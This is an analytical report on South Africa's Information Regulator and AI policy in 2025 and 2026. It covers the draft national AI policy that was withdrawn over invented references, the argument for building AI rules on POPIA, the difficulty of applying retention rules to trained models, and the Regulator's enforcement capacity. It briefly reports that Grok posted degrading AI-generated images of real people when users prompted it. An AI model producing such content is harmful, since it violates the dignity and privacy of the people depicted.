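AI has a small place in the Regulator's published plans for the financial year that began that month. Tlakula's foreword, which appears in both the performance plan and the Information Regulator's *2025/2026 Strategic Plan* (2025), does not mention it. She committed the Regulator to a code of conduct for gated communities and office parks, guidance on sending personal information abroad, a stronger team for security compromises and amendments to PAIA. The guidance on transfers could help South African businesses that send customers' details to foreign AI services. The chief executive's statement reports that the number of performance targets rose from 18 to 26 but does not say that any concern AI.

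In its performance plan's analysis of threats and opportunities, the Information Regulator lists the danger that it will fail to keep up with technology, "particularly AI". It also expects AI to spread misinformation, worsen privacy violations and make traditional training methods obsolete. The opportunities include using AI to produce educational content and forming "AI partnerships", though the plan names no partners. The nearest thing to a commitment is a line about "developing necessary capacity to engage in AI", which has no budget or deadline.

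The plan lists the lack of a clear policy position on legitimate interest among the Regulator's weaknesses. This entry does not mention AI, but legitimate interest is the legal ground a developer would most likely rely on after scraping South Africans' posts from the web. Without a position, the Regulator cannot tell developers in advance what they may do and would have to work out its view during a dispute. It also says it has no clear position on the sale of personal information or on what counts as adequate protection for transfers abroad.

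A year later, Tlakula did discuss generative AI in her foreword to the 2026/27 plan. She also called for amendments to POPIA and PAIA to deal with AI and other changes.

### Data protection as the "bedrock" of AI

South Africa held the G20 presidency in 2025. The Regulator took part in several consultative meetings of the G20's Digital Economy Working Group, and Tlakula addressed the G20 task force on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. A statement by the Information Regulator (2025) summarises her address but does not date it. She argued that countries should make much more use of their data protection and access to information laws, which could help combat what she called information disorders, a term that includes misinformation, and keep AI development centred on people and human rights.

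The Regulator issued that statement on 26 November 2025, four days after G20 leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg. It welcomed the declaration's references to privacy, transparency and explainability in AI, and went further by saying that transparency and data protection "should be the bedrock of AI development, deployment and use".

The statement seems partly to describe existing law, since POPIA, which the Regulator enforces, already applies when someone covered by it develops or uses AI with personal information. The Regulator did not explain what the principle would require of a developer in practice, such as whether a company should publish the sources of its training data or get consent before using people's posts. The call for transparency came less than two weeks after the Regulator announced a settlement with WhatsApp whose terms it would not disclose.

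In the same statement, the Regulator offered to support the government's work on a national AI strategy and the policies needed to carry it out, so that both complied with POPIA and PAIA.

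## 2026: the withdrawn AI policy and the argument for building AI rules on POPIA

The government published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it 16 days later because its reference list contained sources that did not exist. POPIA therefore remained the main law on AI. In the months that followed, Tlakula argued that POPIA should remain the foundation of AI regulation even after South Africa adopts AI-specific rules.

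### The draft policy and its invented references

The draft gave the Regulator a single short paragraph. According to the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), the Regulator would oversee data protection in AI applications and help ensure that AI systems complied with POPIA and PAIA. It already has these duties. The department also proposed seven new bodies:

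- a National AI Commission to coordinate policy;
- an AI Ethics Board to consider bias, privacy and fairness;
- an AI Regulatory Authority to monitor compliance, audit systems and issue certificates;
- an ombudsperson to whom people could take decisions made by AI;
- an insurance fund for people harmed by AI where liability is hard to determine;
- a National AI Safety Institute to develop safety guidelines;
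- a monitoring centre meant to make public services more efficient.

Some of this overlapped with the Regulator's work. The Ethics Board would have dealt with privacy, and a loan applicant rejected by a model could have gone to the ombudsperson or complained to the Regulator under section 71. To manage the overlap, the department proposed to run a forum where the Regulator would coordinate with the communications, competition and financial authorities.

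In February the department had said it would divide AI oversight among existing authorities instead of creating a single regulator, according to Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026). The April draft kept the existing authorities but added a new one with a general power to audit AI, so it is unclear how much of the February decision remained.

The draft would have filled at least one gap in POPIA. It provided for people affected by an automated decision to receive a notice in plain language, which POPIA does not expressly require.

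On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed that the reference list contained fictitious sources and withdrew the draft. He thought the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The department suspended two officials as a precaution and assigned a seven-member panel to review the text. Polity's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) reports that the department expected to send a new version to Cabinet by November.

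That date slipped. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that by late October the redraft was due to go to Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only afterwards. A final policy therefore looks unlikely before mid-2027.

### "Frenemies" and a "free for all"

Tlakula set out her position at a webinar held by the legal publisher Juta in May 2026. *POPIA and AI* (2026), a Juta newsletter produced by Novation Consulting, combines her remarks from the webinar with Novation's commentary. It attributes to her the view that POPIA should remain the "legal backbone" of AI regulation in South Africa, and that AI-specific rules should complement the Act rather than replace it. In 2023 she had doubted whether regulation could cope with AI at all.

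She called POPIA and AI "frenemies" because AI systems often depend on large-scale data collection, profiling and automated decisions. The risks she identified included excessive collection, continuous monitoring, poor data quality, discriminatory outcomes, facial recognition and weak security. She did not think organisations should reject AI simply because it is risky. The newsletter also lists questions for a privacy assessment and warns that POPIA may still apply to data after it has gone into a model, but it does not attribute the questions or the warning to her.

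Tlakula also criticised new laws and policies that mention POPIA only in general terms and do not build in privacy from the start. The draft policy's paragraph on the Regulator is open to this criticism because it calls for compliance with POPIA but does not explain how a developer training a model would comply.

In September she and two senior officials discussed the subject again in an interview with ITWeb. Tlakula told Mzekandaba that the lack of a national AI policy made matters worse, "so it's a free for all". Organisations were writing their own internal policies, if they had any. Taken literally, "free for all" contradicts her position in May, because an organisation that uses personal information in AI already has to follow POPIA. The phrase better describes everything that POPIA leaves out.

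Tlakula also said data privacy "can never stand in the way of innovation". This is too strong as a statement about law, because if POPIA prevents a developer from training a model on health records, it is intentionally standing in the way of that model. She argued more persuasively that data protection concerns human dignity, and that people who would not let strangers do as they wish with their property should feel the same about their personal information.

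Mukelani Dimba, the Regulator's executive for education and communication, said that developers, whom he did not name, tend to treat data protection as an afterthought and invite the Regulator into sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems) only when they want to scale up. "But it's too late by that time," he said. By then a company may have trained its model and signed up customers, so a finding that it should not have collected the data would be expensive to act on.

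The Regulator can open an assessment without being asked, and it can extend the prior-authorisation rules to risky kinds of AI training. Dimba called for thorough audits of how AI systems are developed and process personal information, but did not say that the Regulator had started any. Tlakula was not convinced that organisations practised privacy by default or carried out impact assessments. Her example, which did not involve AI, was a form for a consumer opt-out registry that asked for people's marital status and gender.

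### Why retention is hard to apply to a trained model

In the same interview, Tshepo Boikanyo, the executive for POPIA, said AI models often retain personal information beyond its intended purpose, which conflicts with POPIA, and that "we don't know what then happens with this personal information". He was speaking generally and did not accuse any company.

The retention rule in section 14 is easy enough to apply to an ordinary database. If a bank keeps customers' complaints for five years, an employee can find and delete the old ones when that period ends.

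Suppose the bank has also used those complaints to train a chatbot. Training adjusts many numerical values, called parameters, to make the model better at predicting text. Each complaint slightly changes many parameters, which also reflect many other complaints, so no employee can find one customer's complaint in the model and delete it. Even if the bank destroys the original file, the chatbot may still repeat parts of it in response to certain questions.

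The bank has three main options, none of them very satisfactory. It could retrain the model without the complaint, which works but is expensive and would have to be repeated whenever another retention period ended. It could use machine unlearning, which alters the model's parameters to weaken the effect of particular records, but it is difficult to prove that nothing remains. Or it could filter the chatbot's answers, which is cheap but leaves the information in the model for anyone who gets around the filter. Filtering would therefore probably fail section 14's requirement that destruction prevent a record from being reconstructed in intelligible form.

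This problem does not affect every AI system. A credit-scoring formula with a dozen weights, calculated from 100,000 loans, is unlikely to reveal anything about an individual borrower. Many business chatbots also look up documents in a separate database to answer questions, and an employee can delete a document from that database in the usual way. The problem therefore depends on whether someone could get personal information back out of the particular model. Similarly, Juta explains that the European Data Protection Board does not consider a model trained on personal data automatically anonymous and calls for a case-by-case assessment.

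The law is also less clear than Boikanyo suggested. POPIA's definition of a record is wide and includes material derived from stored information, which would help the Regulator argue that a model is a record. But one of section 14's exceptions lets a responsible party keep a record that it reasonably requires for lawful purposes related to its activities, and a developer would say that running its chatbot is such a purpose. If the developer defined the original purpose as providing and improving the chatbot, it could also argue that the purpose had not ended. The Regulator could reply that section 13 requires a more specific purpose. In a guidance note, the Regulator could tell developers whether it would accept unlearning or filtering, and when it would expect them to retrain a model.

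### The backbone argument, premise by premise

The newsletter gives Tlakula's conclusion but only some of her reasons. With the help of what she and her colleagues have said elsewhere, the argument can be reconstructed as follows:

1. AI systems commonly use personal information, both in training and in operation.
2. POPIA already governs that use, whatever the technology.
3. POPIA's conditions address the main risks of AI.
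4. The Regulator can enforce POPIA now, while a new law and a new body would take years.
5. South Africa should therefore keep POPIA as the base and add AI-specific rules where it falls short.

AI systems commonly use personal information, but the claim that POPIA addresses the main risks is harder to defend, because some serious harms involve no personal information. POPIA does not address the risk that a chatbot could help someone sabotage a water plant or give an engineer a wrong figure for the load on a bridge. It also does not address the job losses from automation that the draft policy itself anticipated.

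Even the invented references, which Tlakula used at the webinar as an example of AI risk, fall largely outside the Act. The main harm was that the government asked the public to comment on a policy that cited nonexistent research. An invented article attributed to a real academic might, however, be inaccurate personal information about that person.

POPIA fits another of Tlakula's examples better. In the foreword to the Regulator's 2026/27 performance plan, she wrote that Grok had "egregiously violated" people's privacy and dignity at the beginning of 2026, after users prompted it to post degrading AI-generated images of real people. A fabricated image of an identifiable woman is still information relating to that woman, so she could complain under POPIA. The Regulator would then have to decide whether the responsible party was the user who asked for the image, the company that built and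 ran the system, or both. Tlakula's statement was not a formal finding, and she did not mention an investigation.

POPIA's reach over developers abroad is also limited, because under section 3 it depends on whether they use equipment in South Africa. Dimba said the Regulator needed to know where AI systems were being developed, which matters under this test. AI-specific rules added to POPIA would have the same limit unless Parliament also changed section 3. A separate AI Act could cover any system offered to people in South Africa, but so could an amended POPIA. The gap is therefore a reason to amend POPIA, but not necessarily to put AI rules in a separate Act.

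### Can the Regulator enforce it?

The argument also depends on the Regulator being able to enforce the Act. At a media briefing on 31 August 2026, Tlakula said the Regulator had issued some fines, "but we could do better". The recent cases are small or contested. According to Mzekandaba, Boikanyo told the briefing that a R100,000 fine on FT Rams Consulting, a direct-marketing firm, was still going through the section 109 process.

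A dispute over school-leaving (matric) results could matter more for AI than any of the fines. The Regulator had issued a notice ordering the Department of Basic Education to stop publishing the results in newspapers. The department appealed, and the High Court held that the way it published them did not involve personally identifiable information. The Regulator's proceedings to enforce the notice then ended. Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, a professor of cyber law and former member of the Regulator, thinks the judges may have been wrong because an examination number is personal information under section 1 of POPIA. In November he was still waiting for the Supreme Court of Appeal's view.

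If the High Court's approach stands, an AI developer could remove the names from a dataset, leave the reference numbers and argue that POPIA no longer applies. The Regulator could try to distinguish the case, since a company with several datasets can match numbers to people far more easily than schoolmates reading a newspaper can, but it would be doing so after losing in the High Court.

The Regulator has set targets for 2026/27 that are below its 2024/25 results, which suggests that its capacity is under strain. It completed 66 per cent of complex POPIA complaints on time in 2024/25 and aims for 50 per cent in 2026/27. A complaint about a training set would almost certainly be complex. The Regulator dealt with all the Enforcement Committee's recommendations on time in 2024/25 and aims for 40 per cent in 2026/27. It also lists among its weaknesses gaps in POPIA that hinder enforcement and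 a lack of capacity to keep up with technology. The WhatsApp case took about three years to reach a notice and ended in a confidential settlement.

These problems show that the Regulator's existing powers are less useful in practice than the argument implies. A new body would not necessarily do better, because it would need to recruit from the same small pool of specialists, and the Regulator already loses staff to private companies. Tlakula's position is sound where AI uses personal information. New rules there should build on POPIA so that companies do not face two conflicting sets of duties. But this is a narrower role than the word "backbone" suggests, because South Africa would need other law for sabotage, engineering errors and job losses.

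### Commitments on AI in 2026

The Regulator's 2026/27 plan contains one commitment that could lead to AI-specific rules, which is to submit amendments to POPIA to the justice minister between January and March 2027. Tlakula wrote that reform of POPIA and PAIA must address AI, big data, misinformation and the trade in personal data, but the plan describes no proposed clauses. It schedules stakeholder engagement on the PAIA amendments but not on the POPIA amendments, so AI developers and their critics may not see the POPIA text until it reaches the minister. The Regulator had expected to submit amendments to both Acts the year before.

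None of the plan's targets for handling complaints, public education or research is specific to AI, but two could be relevant. The Regulator aims to examine nine proposed laws or policies, up from six, and the revised AI policy could be one of them. It also plans to put online the applications for permission to process special personal information and children's information. Some developers would need this permission before training a model on medical or school records.

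South Africa can sometimes add detail to POPIA through regulations, without amending the Act. Lifestyle and Tech's *South Africa data protection recent developments and enforcement trends* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the country finalised regulations under POPIA on how certain bodies process health information. Regulations on AI could follow a similar route if they stayed within the Act's existing powers.

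Mzekandaba's report of the August briefing mentions no new commitment on AI. Tlakula discusses Grok's images in her foreword but does not mention the joint statement on AI-generated imagery that data protection authorities issued in February 2026, so the foreword does not establish whether the Regulator signed it.

### A separate AI body or an AI Act

Snail ka Mtuze, one of the Regulator's first members, argued in November 2026 that the Regulator should not also become the AI regulator. He told a governance conference that he preferred an independent AI institute that would work with the Regulator on data infringements, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *InfoReg must not be AI regulator, says ex-member*. He wanted the President to create the institute by proclamation, so that it would already be in place when the policy arrived, and Parliament to legislate for it afterwards.

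The Regulator's own history is a good reason for him to start early. It began in December 2016 with no office, staff or budget, and its enforcement powers under POPIA took effect only in July 2021. An AI institute that waited for a final policy and then an Act might not issue its first order until the 2030s. But an institute created by proclamation would probably have no power to demand companies' records or fine them until Parliament passed that Act. In the meantime, it could do useful preparation by hiring experts, testing models and advising the government.

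His proposal is compatible with Tlakula's, because she was reportedly discussing which law should form the base and he was discussing which body should be in charge. An AI institute could handle sabotage and engineering failures while the Regulator continued to apply POPIA to training data. The two bodies would still need a rule for cases that fall under both, such as a hospital model that misdiagnoses patients because its records are wrong. The withdrawn policy had left such questions largely to its forum.

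Parliament has begun to consider legislation. *Parly chairperson touts ‘adaptive’ regulatory regime* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that in July Khusela Sangoni-Diko, who chairs Parliament's communications committee, described governance as a strategic advantage rather than a constraint on innovation. By 24 November the committee was weighing a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that the officials rewriting the policy told the committee they had no mandate to brief it. An AI Act would not necessarily conflict with Tlakula's position, because it could leave personal information to POPIA and add duties on safety, testing and notice.

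### The change of leadership

Tlakula will not be in office to argue for the amendments because her second term ended on 30 November 2026. Parliament's justice committee has recommended Lebogang Stroom, a full-time member since 2016 whose own term ended on the same day, as the next chairperson. It has also recommended Siya Seer Hlongwa as a full-time member and Keletso Lesego Lefothane as a part-time one. The Regulator has no quorum until President Ramaphosa makes the appointments. He had not done so when Mzekandaba reported on them on 7 December, and the Regulator's spokesperson could not say when Stroom would start.

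The Regulator's chief executive, Mosalanyane Mosala, retires at the end of December. Boikanyo takes over on 4 January 2027, in the quarter when the POPIA amendments are due to go to the minister.
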